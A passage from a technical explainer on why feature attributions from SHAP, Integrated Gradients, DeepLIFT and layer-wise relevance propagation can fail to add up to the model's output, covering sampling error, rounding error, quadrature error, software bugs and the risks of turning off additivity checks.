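In the three-feature model, the starting point is 2, 2 and 2. If the program samples only the three coalitions of size one, which are all worth 0, the best fit under the constraint is still 2, 2 and 2, the same wrong answer as the equal split. If it also samples the three coalitions of size two, of which {1, 2} is worth 6, the fit becomes 3, 3 and 0. KernelSHAP returns the exact Shapley values for any model when it includes every coalition, and otherwise returns an estimate that still sums exactly to the correct total.

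Recent work on the method therefore concerns which coalitions to sample. Musco and Witter's Leverage SHAP (2025) keeps the regression and draws coalitions according to their leverage, a statistical measure of how much one row of data can influence a fit. A coalition's leverage turns out to be 1/C(d,s), so every size gets the same total probability. KernelSHAP's own weights favour very small and very large coalitions. *Adalina* (2026) sets the sampling rules side by side and derives one that lies between them as the optimum within its own framework. With ten features, they divide the sample like this:

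| Sampling rule | Probability of size s, proportional to | Share for size 1 | Share for size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | 1/[s(d − s)] | 19.6% | 7.1% |
| *Adalina*'s optimum | the square root of that | 15.1% | 9.0% |
| Leverage SHAP | a constant | 11.1% | 11.1% |

The choice can matter a good deal. *Adalina* cites a value function, constructed in 2025 to show this, on which a version of unbiased KernelSHAP does worse than leverage sampling by a factor of √d. That is a worst case, and the difference may be much smaller for typical models.

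"Unbiased" in the table refers to a variant by Covert and Lee (2021) whose estimates are right on average but not necessarily more accurate than the original's. Covert and Lee found that the original has much lower variance for a negligible increase in bias. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) repeats this result as a caution about its own comparison.

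### How wrong the individual numbers can be

Mohammadi and colleagues measured the errors that a forced sum conceals. They trained text classifiers with 5,000 features on four collections of texts, chose 20 texts from each, and computed near-exact Shapley values with their own method as a reference. They then ran SHAP's versions of KernelSHAP and of per-feature sampling with a budget of 1,000 samples. For each text they took the largest error on any feature and divided it by the largest contribution. The medians were:

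| Collection | KernelSHAP | Per-feature sampling |
|---|---|---|
| RT | 26% | 54% |
| sst2 | 12% | 38% |
| SMS spam | 43% | 85% |
| Emotion | 10% | 16% |

KernelSHAP was more accurate than the other estimator on 61 of the 80 texts. Its sum constraint held on every text, yet in a typical spam message at least one word's contribution was off by 43% of the largest contribution. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that neither estimator resolves the attributions with this many samples. More samples would have helped, and they left out a fifth collection, of long film reviews, because it would have needed far more than 1,000 per text.

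Sampling whole orderings can produce contributions that add up but are just as unstable. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley* applies the same mathematics to a different problem, measuring the value of training examples to a model. Two runs of 3,000 orderings each disagreed on 179 of the 800 top-ranked examples, even though the contributions in each run would have added up.

Errors in estimating the value function also cancel out of the sum. Olsen (2023), in *Precision of Individual Shapley Value Explanations*, studied Shapley values whose value function conditions on the known features, so a method has to estimate v(S) from data for every coalition between the empty and full ones. He simulated 1,000 training rows with eight features, for which he could compute the true values, and explained 250 predictions with several estimation methods. The predictions furthest from the centre of the training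 data, where there are few examples to learn from, had large errors under every method. A person with an unusual combination of characteristics is thus likely to get a less accurate explanation, and nobody can detect this from the sum. Most methods still identified the truly influential features in the examples Olsen plotted. He suggests that people who only want a rough ranking can worry less about these errors than people who put the numbers to further use.

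The crudest way to check the sampling error is to run the explainer again with another random seed and compare the two sets of contributions. A bootstrap avoids new model runs by resampling the coalitions already evaluated and refitting. Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, proposes drawing each coalition at most once and adapts the bootstrap to account for the sampling error disappearing once every coalition has been drawn. Ten features have only 1,022 coalitions besides the empty and full ones, so a sample of 1,000 without repeats is nearly a complete calculation, and an ordinary bootstrap would overstate its error. None of these checks would detect the errors Olsen describes, because they use the estimated v(S) without testing it.

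Some models don't require sampling. Mohammadi and colleagues' method, QuadraSHAP, applies to models that are sums of products with one factor per feature, including many kernel methods, some regression models and decision trees. It replaces the sum over coalitions with an integral, which it evaluates at a limited number of points. It calculates in advance how many points guarantee that *every* contribution is within a chosen tolerance, which an additivity check cannot guarantee. With 1,000 features and a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the typical number of points ranged from 4 to 43 depending on the kind of model, compared with 500 for an exact answer. The guarantee doesn't cover rounding error or the error from using a small background sample to represent the whole population.

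### Why TreeSHAP is exact

TreeSHAP can compute the Shapley values of decision trees without sampling because each leaf, an end point that holds an output value, is a very simple game.

SHAP's tutorial on small trees includes a tree that outputs 1 when x₀ and x₁ are both 1, and 0 otherwise. In the training data, each feature is 1 half the time, independently of the other. Only one leaf has a nonzero value. When neither feature is known, half the rows pass the first split and half of those pass the second, so the leaf contributes 1 × ½ × ½ = 0.25, which is the baseline. When x₀ is known to be 1, its factor of ½ becomes 1 and the leaf contributes 0.5. When both are known to be 1, it contributes 1. Each feature adds 0.25 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, so each gets the average, 0.375, and 0.25 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.

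Each leaf's value is multiplied by one factor for each feature on the path that leads to it. A known feature's factor is 1 if the input follows the path and 0 if it doesn't, and an unknown feature's factor is the share of training rows that follow it. Features that aren't on the path get no attribution from that leaf. A path with six splits involves at most six features, even if the model has hundreds. TreeSHAP keeps totals for each coalition size, so it doesn't have to list even those features' coalitions. It then adds up the results over leaves and trees. Sarpong and Commey give the running time as proportional to TLD² for T trees with L leaves and depth D.

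Unlike KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP calculates each contribution separately and never adjusts them to match a total, so a matching sum is some evidence that the calculation worked. *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, which found rounding-level gaps for single trees and random forests as well, cautions that this confirms numerical consistency but does not show that the attributions are causally valid.

Exactness is also relative to a value function, and TreeSHAP offers two. The one just described, called path-dependent, takes its proportions from the tree. The other, called interventional, fills in unknown features from a background dataset. Wettenstein and colleagues note that path-dependent values can differ between equivalent trees. Suppose 1,000 training rows have two yes-or-no features, A and B. In 400 rows both are 0 and the outcome is 0, in 400 both are 1 and the outcome is 100, and in the other 200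 exactly one is 1 and the outcome is 50. A tree that splits on A first and a tree that splits on B first both fit these data perfectly and make identical predictions for every input. For the input (1,1), path-dependent TreeSHAP gives A 32.5 and B 17.5 in the first tree, and the reverse in the second. Interventional TreeSHAP gives each feature 25 in both trees. All these pairs sum to 50, the prediction of 100 minus the baseline of 50.

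SHAP also has a faster option, `approximate`, that uses only the order in which the tree makes its splits. Its steps telescope, so its sum matches too. In the small tree above, it gives 0.25 to the feature in the first split and 0.5 to the feature in the second, although the two play identical roles. According to SHAP's documentation, this shortcut puts too much weight on the lower splits.

### When exact arithmetic breaks down

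TreeSHAP's formula is exact, but rounding errors can still make its computed results wrong. Its totals for each coalition size grow like binomial coefficients, and it recovers each contribution by adding and subtracting these totals. In the deepest benchmark model that Wettenstein and colleagues tested, a single path involved up to 48 different features, and the largest binomial coefficient for 48 is about 3.2 × 10¹³. Double precision gives numbers of that size only two or three reliable decimal places. When they nearly cancel, what remains is rounding error, which then accumulates over all the leaves.

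Attempts to speed up the calculation have made numerical errors worse. Linear TreeShap, a faster exact algorithm, inverts a matrix, which turns tiny errors into large ones. In *TreeGrad-Ranker*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) measured its errors at up to 10¹⁵ times those of their own replacement.

The replacements that appeared in 2026 rely on the integral that QuadraSHAP also uses. In the delivery model, suppose that when one feature arrives, the other is already present with probability t. Rain then adds 2 + 4t minutes on average and rush hour adds 3 + 4t. At t = 0 these are the contributions from adding one feature at a time, 2 and 3, and at t = 1 they are those from removing one at a time, 6 and 7. Their sum is 5 + 8t, which equals the correct total of 9 only at t = ½. Averaged over all values of t from 0 to 1, the contributions are 4 and 5, the Shapley values. Since both are straight lines in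 t, a single evaluation at the midpoint gives the exact average. Longer paths produce curves and need more points, but Wettenstein and colleagues found that eight were enough in practice to reach the limit of single precision, even for very deep trees. Every factor they multiply is positive and of moderate size, so the calculation doesn't require large numbers to cancel.

Wettenstein and colleagues' version is part of XGBoost's code for the release after 3.2.0. SHAP uses XGBoost's own code to compute path-dependent explanations of XGBoost models, so SHAP users get the new algorithm when they update XGBoost. According to its documentation, shapiq, a Python library for Shapley values and interactions, uses the same approach by default for path-dependent tree explanations. If a gap still appears on a deep tree, it makes sense to check which algorithm produced it before suspecting the model.

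### What SHAP's additivity check does

SHAP's tree explainer has an option called `check_additivity`, which is on by default. For each row, it adds the contributions to the expected value and raises an error if the total differs too much from the model's output. According to SHAP's documentation, the check takes little time and can catch unforeseen errors.

The check runs only when the explanation is of the model's margin. If a user asks for contributions to probabilities or to the model's loss, the check doesn't run even when the option is set to true, and the documentation's description of the option doesn't mention a message telling the user so. Seldon, whose Alibi library offers the same tree explanations, describes the same restriction. Anyone explaining probabilities has to do the subtraction by hand to check the sum.

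The documentation doesn't state the tolerance, and the option only turns the check on or off, so users can't adjust how strict it is. One of the project's own tests, reproduced by the code-security company Snyk, fits ten trees of depth ten to census data and requires the largest gap over the test rows to be below 10⁻⁶. That limit applies to the developers' small models. Passing the check on a user's model doesn't imply the same precision, so anyone who needs to know the size of the gap would have to compute it.

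### Failures on record

SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) record a long series of repairs to the check and to the calculations it tests:

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32.0 | November 2019 | Adds the check for tree models and neural networks |
| 0.34.0 | December 2019 | Fixes a tolerance that was too tight for tree models |
| 0.47.1 | March 2025 | Fixes tight tolerances again, and an integer overflow that made the check fail |
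| 0.52.0 | May 2026 | Fixes constant offsets in multiclass sums from the GPU tree explainer |

Both tolerance fixes address false alarms, in which the contributions were acceptable but the check was too strict. The first fix came less than two months after the check was introduced, and the problem returned five years later. Such false alarms teach users to suppress the error.

The overflow was a real arithmetic error. An unsigned 32-bit integer can hold values up to 4,294,967,295 and then wraps around to zero, so a program that passes this limit continues with a small number instead of a huge one, usually without warning. The additivity check exposed the error in this case. The same release corrected wrong SHAP values for rows with missing data in tree models from newer versions of scikit-learn.

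The multiclass fault came from converting the model. XGBoost starts each prediction with a base score and adds the trees' outputs to it. A model with several classes can have a separate base score for each, and SHAP's GPU explainer wasn't preserving them. If three classes have base scores of 0.4, −0.1 and −0.3 and an explainer treats all three as zero, each class's gap equals its base score on every row, even if the contributions are correct.

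The base score also caused a failure when XGBoost 3.1 began storing it as a list, because SHAP's loader required a single number. SHAP then reported that it didn't support such models, according to guillaume-vignal, in *Bug Report*, and the explanation library Shapash restricted its users to older versions of XGBoost. This failure is less harmful than an offset because nobody receives a wrong explanation.

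In *SHAP Exception* (2021), a user describes explaining one prediction from a model with 164 features, trained on 421,570 rows. The model's output was 106,205.58, but the contributions summed to about 25.7 trillion, roughly 240 million times too much. The data had the right number of columns, and reinstalling SHAP from its source code didn't help. The model was an ensemble of randomised trees with no depth limit, so the cancellation problem described above is a plausible cause. But the user also reports that retraining on just 500 rows didn't help, although this should give much shallower trees, so depth may not be the full explanation.

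### Switching the check off

The error message in that case ends with the option of setting `check_additivity=False` if the difference is acceptable. This turns off the check without changing any of the contributions, so this user would have received an explanation that was wrong by trillions.

An error that large would look absurd on a chart, so moderate errors are the greater risk. If a fault moves a contribution from 0.30 to 0.45, the chart looks normal, and the failed check may have been the only sign of trouble. Because one bad row raises the error for a whole batch, users are strongly tempted to turn the check off for every row to get results for the good ones.

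EconML, a library for estimating causal effects, disables SHAP's additivity check when it calls SHAP. A change to a class name in SHAP 0.43 accidentally re-enabled the check, and jcreinhold (2024) submitted a fix to disable it again. There may be good reasons to disable the check in a library that explains unusual models, but the absence of an error in EconML doesn't show that the contributions add up.

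Retrying with the interventional option, the message's other suggestion, may well make the error go away, but it also changes the value function. For the two equivalent trees above, it would change contributions of 32.5 and 17.5 to 25 and 25. Anyone who does this has to describe the result as an answer to a different question.

The switch is safer as a diagnostic. A user can turn the check off for one run, withhold the contributions from anyone who might rely on them, and compute the gap on every row against the original model's margin. If the largest gap is no bigger than rounding error for outputs of that size, the tolerance was too tight, and it is reasonable to leave the check off and keep computing the gap manually. If the largest gap is bigger, the contributions shouldn't be used until someone has found the cause.

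## Gaps in gradient and relevance-propagation methods

Neural networks rarely allow the kind of exact calculation that works for trees, but their gradients are quick to compute. A gradient lists the slope of the output with respect to each input feature, and a single backward pass through the network, from output to input, gives all the slopes. Several popular methods turn these slopes, or modified versions of them, into contributions.

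The simplest method, gradient-times-input, multiplies each feature's slope by its value. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that this implicitly uses a baseline of all zeros. The method extends the slope at the input in a straight line back to zero. This is exact for a linear model but can be badly wrong for a curved one. For example, f(x) = 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ climbs steeply from 0 and then flattens out. At x = 1 the output is 0.993 but the slope is 0.034, so the contribution is 0.034 and the relative gap is 97%.

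The gap can also be many times the output. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a ReLU with a bias of −10, so f(x) = ReLU(x − 10). At x = 11, the output and the slope are both 1, so gradient-times-input gives x a contribution of 11 and leaves a gap of −10. The contribution jumps from 0 to 10 as x passes 10, although the output hardly changes.

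### Integrated Gradients and the fundamental theorem

Integrated Gradients replaces the slope at the input with the average slope along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the input x:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

These contributions add up because of the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(t) be the model's output a fraction t of the way along the line, so that g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x). By the chain rule, the rate at which the output changes is

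g′(t) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′))

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) on the left and the sum of the contributions on the right. Therefore Σφᵢ = f(x) − f(x′), and the gap is zero if φ₀ is the output at the baseline.

In the delivery model, the line passes through inputs such as "half raining", and the average slopes along it are 4 and 5, the same as the Shapley values. But the two methods often disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line, while the Shapley value gives each feature ½. They say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

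The same proof gives an exact sum for any smooth path between the two points, not only the straight line. A path that brings in the rain first and then the rush hour gives 2 and 7. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats choosing the path and dividing up the change along it as separate problems.

The proof requires the slopes to exist almost everywhere on the line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, show that this fails for max(x₁, x₂) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the two inputs are tied at every point and so neither slope is defined. Software still returns attributions. If a network computes the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, and the software takes the slope of a ReLU at zero to be 0, then x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. The sum is right, but the split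 depends on how the network computes the maximum and which slope the software uses at zero.

### What a finite sum leaves out

For most networks nobody can compute the integral exactly, so software takes a weighted average of the slopes at a limited number of points. This introduces quadrature error. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* proves that, for ordinary sums of this type, the additivity gap equals the total quadrature error over all the features.

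Sundararajan and colleagues' formula divides the line into m equal steps and uses the slope at the end of each. For f(x) = 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ, the slope falls from 5 at the baseline to 0.034 at the input, so the end of a step always has the lowest slope in it and the sum comes out too small. With ten steps it is 0.766 instead of 0.993. Other rules use the start of each step, its midpoint, or the average of its two ends (the trapezoidal rule). Their relative gaps, with a minus sign where the sum is too large, are:

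| Rule | 10 steps | 50 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of each step | 22.9% | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| Start of each step | −27.1% | −5.1% | −0.8% |
| Trapezoidal | −2.1% | −0.08% | −0.002% |
| Midpoint | 1.0% | 0.04% | 0.001% |

Doubling the steps roughly halves the error in the first two rows and quarters it in the last two. Ten midpoint steps are therefore nearly as accurate as 300 endpoint steps, with a thirtieth of the computation.

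The original advice to use 20 to 300 steps and check the sum was for the endpoint rule. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation model, which they describe as highly nonlinear. TensorFlow's tutorial on the method uses the trapezoidal rule and still warns that an accurate answer can take thousands of steps. One reason appears in its example, where the network's probability for "fireboat" levels off about 60% of the way from a black image to a photograph of a fireboat, so roughly 40% of evenly spaced points fall where the probability barely changes. DEEL-AI's *Integrated Gradients*, the documentation of another library, also uses the trapezoidal rule instead of sampling the start of each step.

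Captum, Meta's attribution library for PyTorch, offers all four rules in the table but defaults to a fifth, Gauss-Legendre quadrature, with 50 points. This rule spaces its points unevenly and weights them so that m points integrate any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly. For the exponential curve, three points leave a gap of 0.4% and five leave less than 0.001%.

That advantage depends on smoothness. TensorFlow's tutorial includes a toy model that rises in a straight line to 0.8 and then stays flat, so its slope drops from 1 to 0. Between 0 and 1, three Gauss-Legendre points leave a gap of 9.7% and five leave −10.2%. Networks built from ReLUs have many such kinks, though each usually affects only a small part of the output. Testing an integration rule on the actual network is safer than relying on the rule's reputation for accuracy.

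### Reading the convergence delta

For each example, Captum can return a "convergence delta", the sum of the contributions minus the difference between the two outputs. The delta has the opposite sign to r. Captum returns it only on request, so a user who keeps the default settings gets no warning of a large gap.

Two other settings affect the subtraction. If the user supplies no baseline, Captum uses zeros, so φ₀ is the output for an all-zero input. Using the average prediction as φ₀ would produce a false gap. Turning off the `multiply_by_inputs` option gives average slopes without the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), and these need not add up to the change in output.

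A large delta shows that the integral is inaccurate, but delta can also be small because errors cancel. For example, suppose f = (1 − e⁻⁵ˣ¹) + e⁻⁵ˣ², and features x1 and x2 both go from 0 to 1. Their true contributions are +0.993 and −0.993. Ten steps, with the gradient taken at the end of each, give +0.766 and −0.766, so both contributions are 23% too small but delta is zero. A better test is to double the number of steps and check whether the individual contributions change, as well as their sum.

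### Measured gaps, and a network without quadrature error

Zhang and colleagues measured the gap on photographs of birds, using a standard image classifier, ResNet-18. Their paths came from a generative model and were slightly curved, so the figures may not carry over to ordinary Integrated Gradients, but the sums work in the same way. The average relative error fell as they added steps:

| Steps | Mean absolute gap | Relative error |
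|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.483 | 19.30% |
| 20 | 0.895 | 11.65% |
| 50 | 0.411 | 5.34% |
| 100 | 0.229 | 2.98% |
| 200 | 0.101 | 1.34% |

Using twenty times as many steps reduced the relative error by a factor of about 14. Zhang and colleagues regard 50 steps as a practical balance. But the gaps at that setting had a mean of 0.411 and a standard deviation of 0.317, so some images must have had considerably larger gaps. An average error of 5.34% would also exceed the 0.05 threshold above which Google Cloud's Vertex AI guide suggests making changes.

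They also prove that the gap is at most MV²/(2K), where M is a bound on the model's curvature along the path (the size of its matrix of second derivatives), V is the length of the path and K is the number of equal steps. The proof adds up the error from treating the model as linear within each step.

The bound can be loose. The exponential curve has a maximum curvature of 25 and a path of length 1, so 50 steps guarantee a gap of at most 0.25. The actual gap is about 0.05 with the rule that uses the slope at the start of each step. The bound is larger because it assumes a curvature of 25 along the whole path, while the curvature is that high only at the very beginning. The bound doesn't strictly apply to ReLU networks, which have no finite curvature at their kinks.

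A more radical approach is to design the network so that a finite sum gives the integral exactly. APEX, a polynomial framework, does this for graph neural networks, which make predictions about linked items such as the atoms in a molecule. It replaces the ReLU with z + θz², where θ is learned, and normalisation with a learned scaling factor. Each block then at most doubles the polynomial's degree. After L blocks the output has degree at most 2ᴸ and its slopes have degree at most 2ᴸ − 1, so Gauss-Legendre quadrature with 2ᴸ⁻¹ points integrates them exactly.

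In experiments with four blocks, eight points reduced the gap to single-precision rounding error. The endpoint, trapezoidal and Simpson rules still had visible errors with few points. Compared with a standard design, the polynomial networks lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on four of five datasets and gained slightly on the fifth. However, the number of points required doubles with each block, so ten blocks would need 512. The guarantee also covers only raw scores, because converting them to probabilities is not a polynomial operation, and it does not apply to existing ReLU networks.

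### DeepLIFT's summation-to-delta

DeepLIFT uses finite differences instead of the integral. It runs the network on the input and on a reference input, and records how much each neuron's activation differs between the two. It then passes contributions backwards using a multiplier for each connection, which is the source neuron's contribution divided by its difference in activation.

In DeepLIFT, input i of a linear layer contributes its weight times its difference from the reference, wᵢΔxᵢ. The bias cancels out because it is the same for the input and the reference. For a function of one variable, such as a ReLU, the Rescale rule uses Δy/Δx as the multiplier. On the exponential curve this is 0.993/1, so DeepLIFT gets the exact total in one backward pass. On ReLU(x − 10) at x = 11, with a reference of 0, the multiplier is 1/11 and the contribution is 1, whereas gradient-times-input gave 11.

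The multipliers combine across layers like slopes, by multiplying along each route through the network and adding up the routes. If the contributions are exact at each layer, they are exact overall. Suppose inputs xᵢ feed neurons yⱼ, which feed an output z. Then

Σᵢ Δxᵢ Σⱼ mᵢⱼmⱼ = Σⱼ mⱼ (Σᵢ mᵢⱼΔxᵢ) = Σⱼ mⱼΔyⱼ = Δz

where mᵢⱼ is the multiplier from xᵢ to yⱼ and mⱼ is the one from yⱼ to z. This is the summation-to-delta property. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), the first paper on DeepLIFT, adds that the sum must run over a complete set of inputs with none redundant. Adding the contributions of the pixels to those of a hidden layer would count the same change twice.

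An exact sum doesn't make the split unique, because the finite differences depend on how a network arranges its calculation. Take these two networks:

- A: ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- B: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Networks A and B give the same output for every input. For the input (3, 1), both output 1. With a reference of (0, 0), the Rescale rule assigns the two features 1.5 and −0.5 in network A but 2 and −1 in network B. Integrated Gradients assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks because it uses only the slopes of the overall function. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this dependence on the implementation a fundamental weakness of DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation.

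Shrikumar and colleagues also pointed out that, for min(x₁, x₂), the Rescale rule gives all the credit to the smaller input, as Integrated Gradients does. Their remedy, the RevealCancel rule, handles positive and negative influences separately and averages the effect of adding each one first or second. It gives each input half the credit, matching the Shapley value, and the gap is zero in all these cases.

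### DeepSHAP and operations without a rule

DeepSHAP, which SHAP provides as `DeepExplainer`, runs DeepLIFT against many background examples and averages the results. The baseline value is the model's average output over those examples, and the contributions should sum to f(x) minus that average. SHAP's documentation suggests 100 background examples for a good estimate of the expected values and 1,000 for a very good one. More examples make the baseline more representative, but they don't fix a gap between the sum and its target, because the sum should already be exact for each example.

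Most gaps in DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP come from the software. PyTorch implementations typically attach a small program, called a hook, to each nonlinear layer to replace the layer's ordinary slope with DeepLIFT's multiplier. If a nonlinear operation has no hook, the ordinary slope is used instead. For example, suppose a model squares its input, the reference is 0 and the input is 3. The output rises from 0 to 9, so the correct multiplier is 9/3 = 3. Without a hook, the multiplier is the slope at 3, which is 6. This gives a contribution of 6 × 3 = 18 and a gap of 9 − 18 = −9.

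According to Captum's source code, hooks on layers miss direct calls such as `torch.exp(x)`. Captum now has separate rules for a list of these operations, including exponentials, squares and several activation functions. A custom operation outside the list could still leave a gap.

Multiplication needs its own rule when both factors change. In the delivery model, using the ordinary slopes at (1, 1) counts the joint effect twice, as does removing one feature at a time. Captum and SHAP's `DeepExplainer` divide the change in a product symmetrically, multiplying each factor's difference from its reference value by the average of the other factor's actual and reference values. Each feature then gets half of the joint effect, as with the Shapley value.

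Reusing a layer object can cause a less visible fault. Suppose a network computes ReLU(ReLU(x − 1) − 1) and the programmer uses one ReLU object for both steps. For x = 4 and a reference of 0, the correct multipliers are 3/4 for the inner step and 2/3 for the outer one, and 4 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 2, the full change in output. An implementation that stores only one set of activations per object overwrites the inner step's activations with the outer step's, so it uses 2/3 twice and gets 1.78, leaving a gap of 0.22. Creating a separate ReLU object for each step prevents this.

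*Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial for the DNA-model analysis library tangermeme, shows how an unrecognised layer can cause additivity gaps. Its example model predicts where the protein GATA2 binds to a DNA sequence. To explain the model's 1,000-number binding profile, the tutorial combines the numbers into a single score, weighting each raw score by its softmax probability. A custom nonlinear layer performed this step, but tangermeme didn't recognise it, and the absolute gaps against 20 reference sequences ranged from 0.66 to 1.40. Registering the layer as nonlinear reduced them to around 10⁻⁷.

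The first attempt at the repair registered the whole step, including the final addition of all the numbers. This caused an error because Tangermeme's rule requires a layer to have as many outputs as inputs. The second attempt worked by separating the nonlinear multiplication from the final addition and registering only the multiplication.

The same tutorial also describes a false alarm. For a simpler output of the model, Captum reported deltas between −2.3 and −3.8, although its attributions matched tangermeme's, whose gaps were at rounding level. The cause was a correction used for DNA, where one letter at a position rules out the other three. Captum measured the delta after applying this correction, and the corrected attributions no longer satisfy summation-to-delta. Without the correction, Captum's deltas were also around 10⁻⁷. Users couldn't easily recompute the delta themselves, because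 the check needs a separate result for each reference and Captum had already averaged them.

`DeepExplainer` has the same `check_additivity` option as SHAP's tree explainer, also on by default and with no stated tolerance. The check helps detect operations without a proper rule, which tend to make the attributions add up to the wrong total. But the explanation averages over background examples, so a gap of +0.8 against one example could cancel a gap of −0.8 against another, and the check would miss both. Developers have sometimes responded to a failure by disabling the check. In one GitHub issue, a developer did so "for now" in tests of models built with skorch, a PyTorch wrapper, after noting that the values might be inaccurate.

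### Conservation and absorption in relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output, calls it relevance and passes it back one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they added to its total:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ, where zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of input i, wᵢⱼ is its weight in neuron j and bⱼ is the neuron's bias. Under conservation, every layer passes back exactly as much relevance as it receives, so the features' relevances sum to the output.

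Bias terms break additivity in relevance propagation because they absorb some of the relevance being passed back to the inputs. Consider a neuron with two inputs that add 5 and −2 to its total and a bias that adds 1, for a total of 4. If the neuron has 4 units of relevance to pass back, the inputs get 5 and −2, which sum to 3, and the bias absorbs the remaining unit. The explanation omits that unit because the bias isn't a feature.

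A second loss comes from a small number, ε, that implementations add to the size of zⱼ to avoid dividing by something close to zero. An unrealistically large ε of 1 makes the effect easy to see:

| | Basic rule | With ε = 1 | Bias shared equally, no ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Second input | −2 | −1.6 | −1.5 |
| Sum over inputs | 3 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Absorbed by the bias | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
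| Absorbed by ε | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

ε matters most for neurons whose inputs nearly cancel. If two inputs add 5 and −4.99 and there is no bias, the total is 0.01. A neuron with 2 units of relevance then passes back 1,000 and −998, which still sum to 2 but are useless as an explanation. With ε = 0.01 they become 500 and −499, and half the relevance disappears. So ε gives up some conservation for stability, and a gap of exactly zero isn't necessarily better.

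Losses can build up over many layers. If each layer passed back 90% of what it received, only 35% would be left after ten layers. Dividing the bias's share among the inputs, as in the last column of the table, restores the sum but credits features with an amount that would be present without them.

Whether absorbed relevance counts as a gap depends on the baseline value. LRP in effect uses φ₀ = 0, which makes the gap 1 in the example. DeepLIFT with a zero reference instead sets φ₀ to the neuron's output when both inputs are zero, which is its bias of 1, so the same contributions of 5 and −2 leave no gap. In deeper networks, this baseline doesn't generally remove the gap, because a bias also affects which ReLUs are active. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 11, LRP assigns a relevance of 11 to x and −10 to the bias, but the output at x = 0 is 0, so the gap is −10 with either baseline.

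Gradient-times-input gives the same numbers. Shrikumar and colleagues report that the original LRP rules, without adjustments for numerical stability, match gradient-times-input up to a scaling factor. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), citing Ancona and colleagues, says DeepLIFT's Rescale rule also matches both if the reference is zero and the activation function passes through the origin. Those conditions are not enough, because tanh passes through the origin, yet at x = 2 the Rescale rule gives 0.96 and gradient-times-input gives 0.14. The methods can differ even for ReLUs when there are biases, as with ReLU(x − 10).

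According to Sarpong and Commey, LRP matches gradient-times-input only in ReLU networks without biases. Doubling every input to such a network doubles the output, so gradient-times-input leaves no gap. The APEX paper cites a proof by Hesse and colleagues that this type of network allows an exact attribution from a single forward and backward pass. Outside such special cases, gradient-times-input gives an exact sum only by coincidence.

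### Attention and normalisation in transformers

The basic LRP rule doesn't work well for two components of transformers, the networks behind large language models. Attention takes a weighted average of information from different words, using weights that the network also computes from those words. Normalisation divides a layer's activations by a measure of their overall size.

Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the result is 2. Gradient-times-input assigns a relevance of 2 to the weight and 2 to the value, for a total of 4, which is double the result.

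Normalisation has the opposite effect. Suppose a layer divides the activations 3 and 4 by their combined length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the network uses the first result, 0.6. The slopes of this result with respect to the two activations are 0.128 and −0.096. Multiplied by the activations, these give 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to zero. This happens for any input, because doubling both activations leaves the result unchanged. Such a layer therefore loses all the relevance that enters it. Real layers add a small constant to the divisor, so a little relevance remains.

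*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proposed treating both the attention weights and the normalisation divisor as constants during the backward pass. In the examples above, the value of 4 then gets the full 2 units, and the activation of 3 gets 3/5 = 0.6. Both sums are exact. However, words get no credit for influencing the attention weights, even though this may be the main thing they do.

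*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by dividing the product's relevance equally between the weight and the value, 1 unit each, and passing the weight's share back through the softmax function that produced the weight. To do so, it replaces softmax with a linear approximation at the current scores, and the constant term of the approximation absorbs relevance much as a bias does.

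The loss can be substantial. For two words with scores of 1 and 0, softmax gives the first a weight of 0.731. The approximation attributes 0.197 of this to the scores and leaves 0.534, or 73%, in the constant. AttnLRP gives up some conservation to include the route through the attention weights, so comparing methods only by the size of their gaps would favour the method that ignores that route.

*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) identifies another loss of relevance at the input. Many transformers represent word order by adding a positional encoding to each word's representation. Earlier LRP methods for transformers left out the relevance of these encodings. If a word's own representation receives 3 units of relevance and its position receives 1, a list of word relevances accounts for only 3 of the 4 units. Bakish and colleagues instead assign relevance to pairs of words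 and positions, so the explanation includes the effect of word order.

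## Gaps when a simpler model is explained in place of the real one

Some methods never divide up the real model's output. They build a simpler substitute, g, that imitates the model f and has parts that are easy to add up, and they present those parts as the explanation. The additivity gap then has two components:

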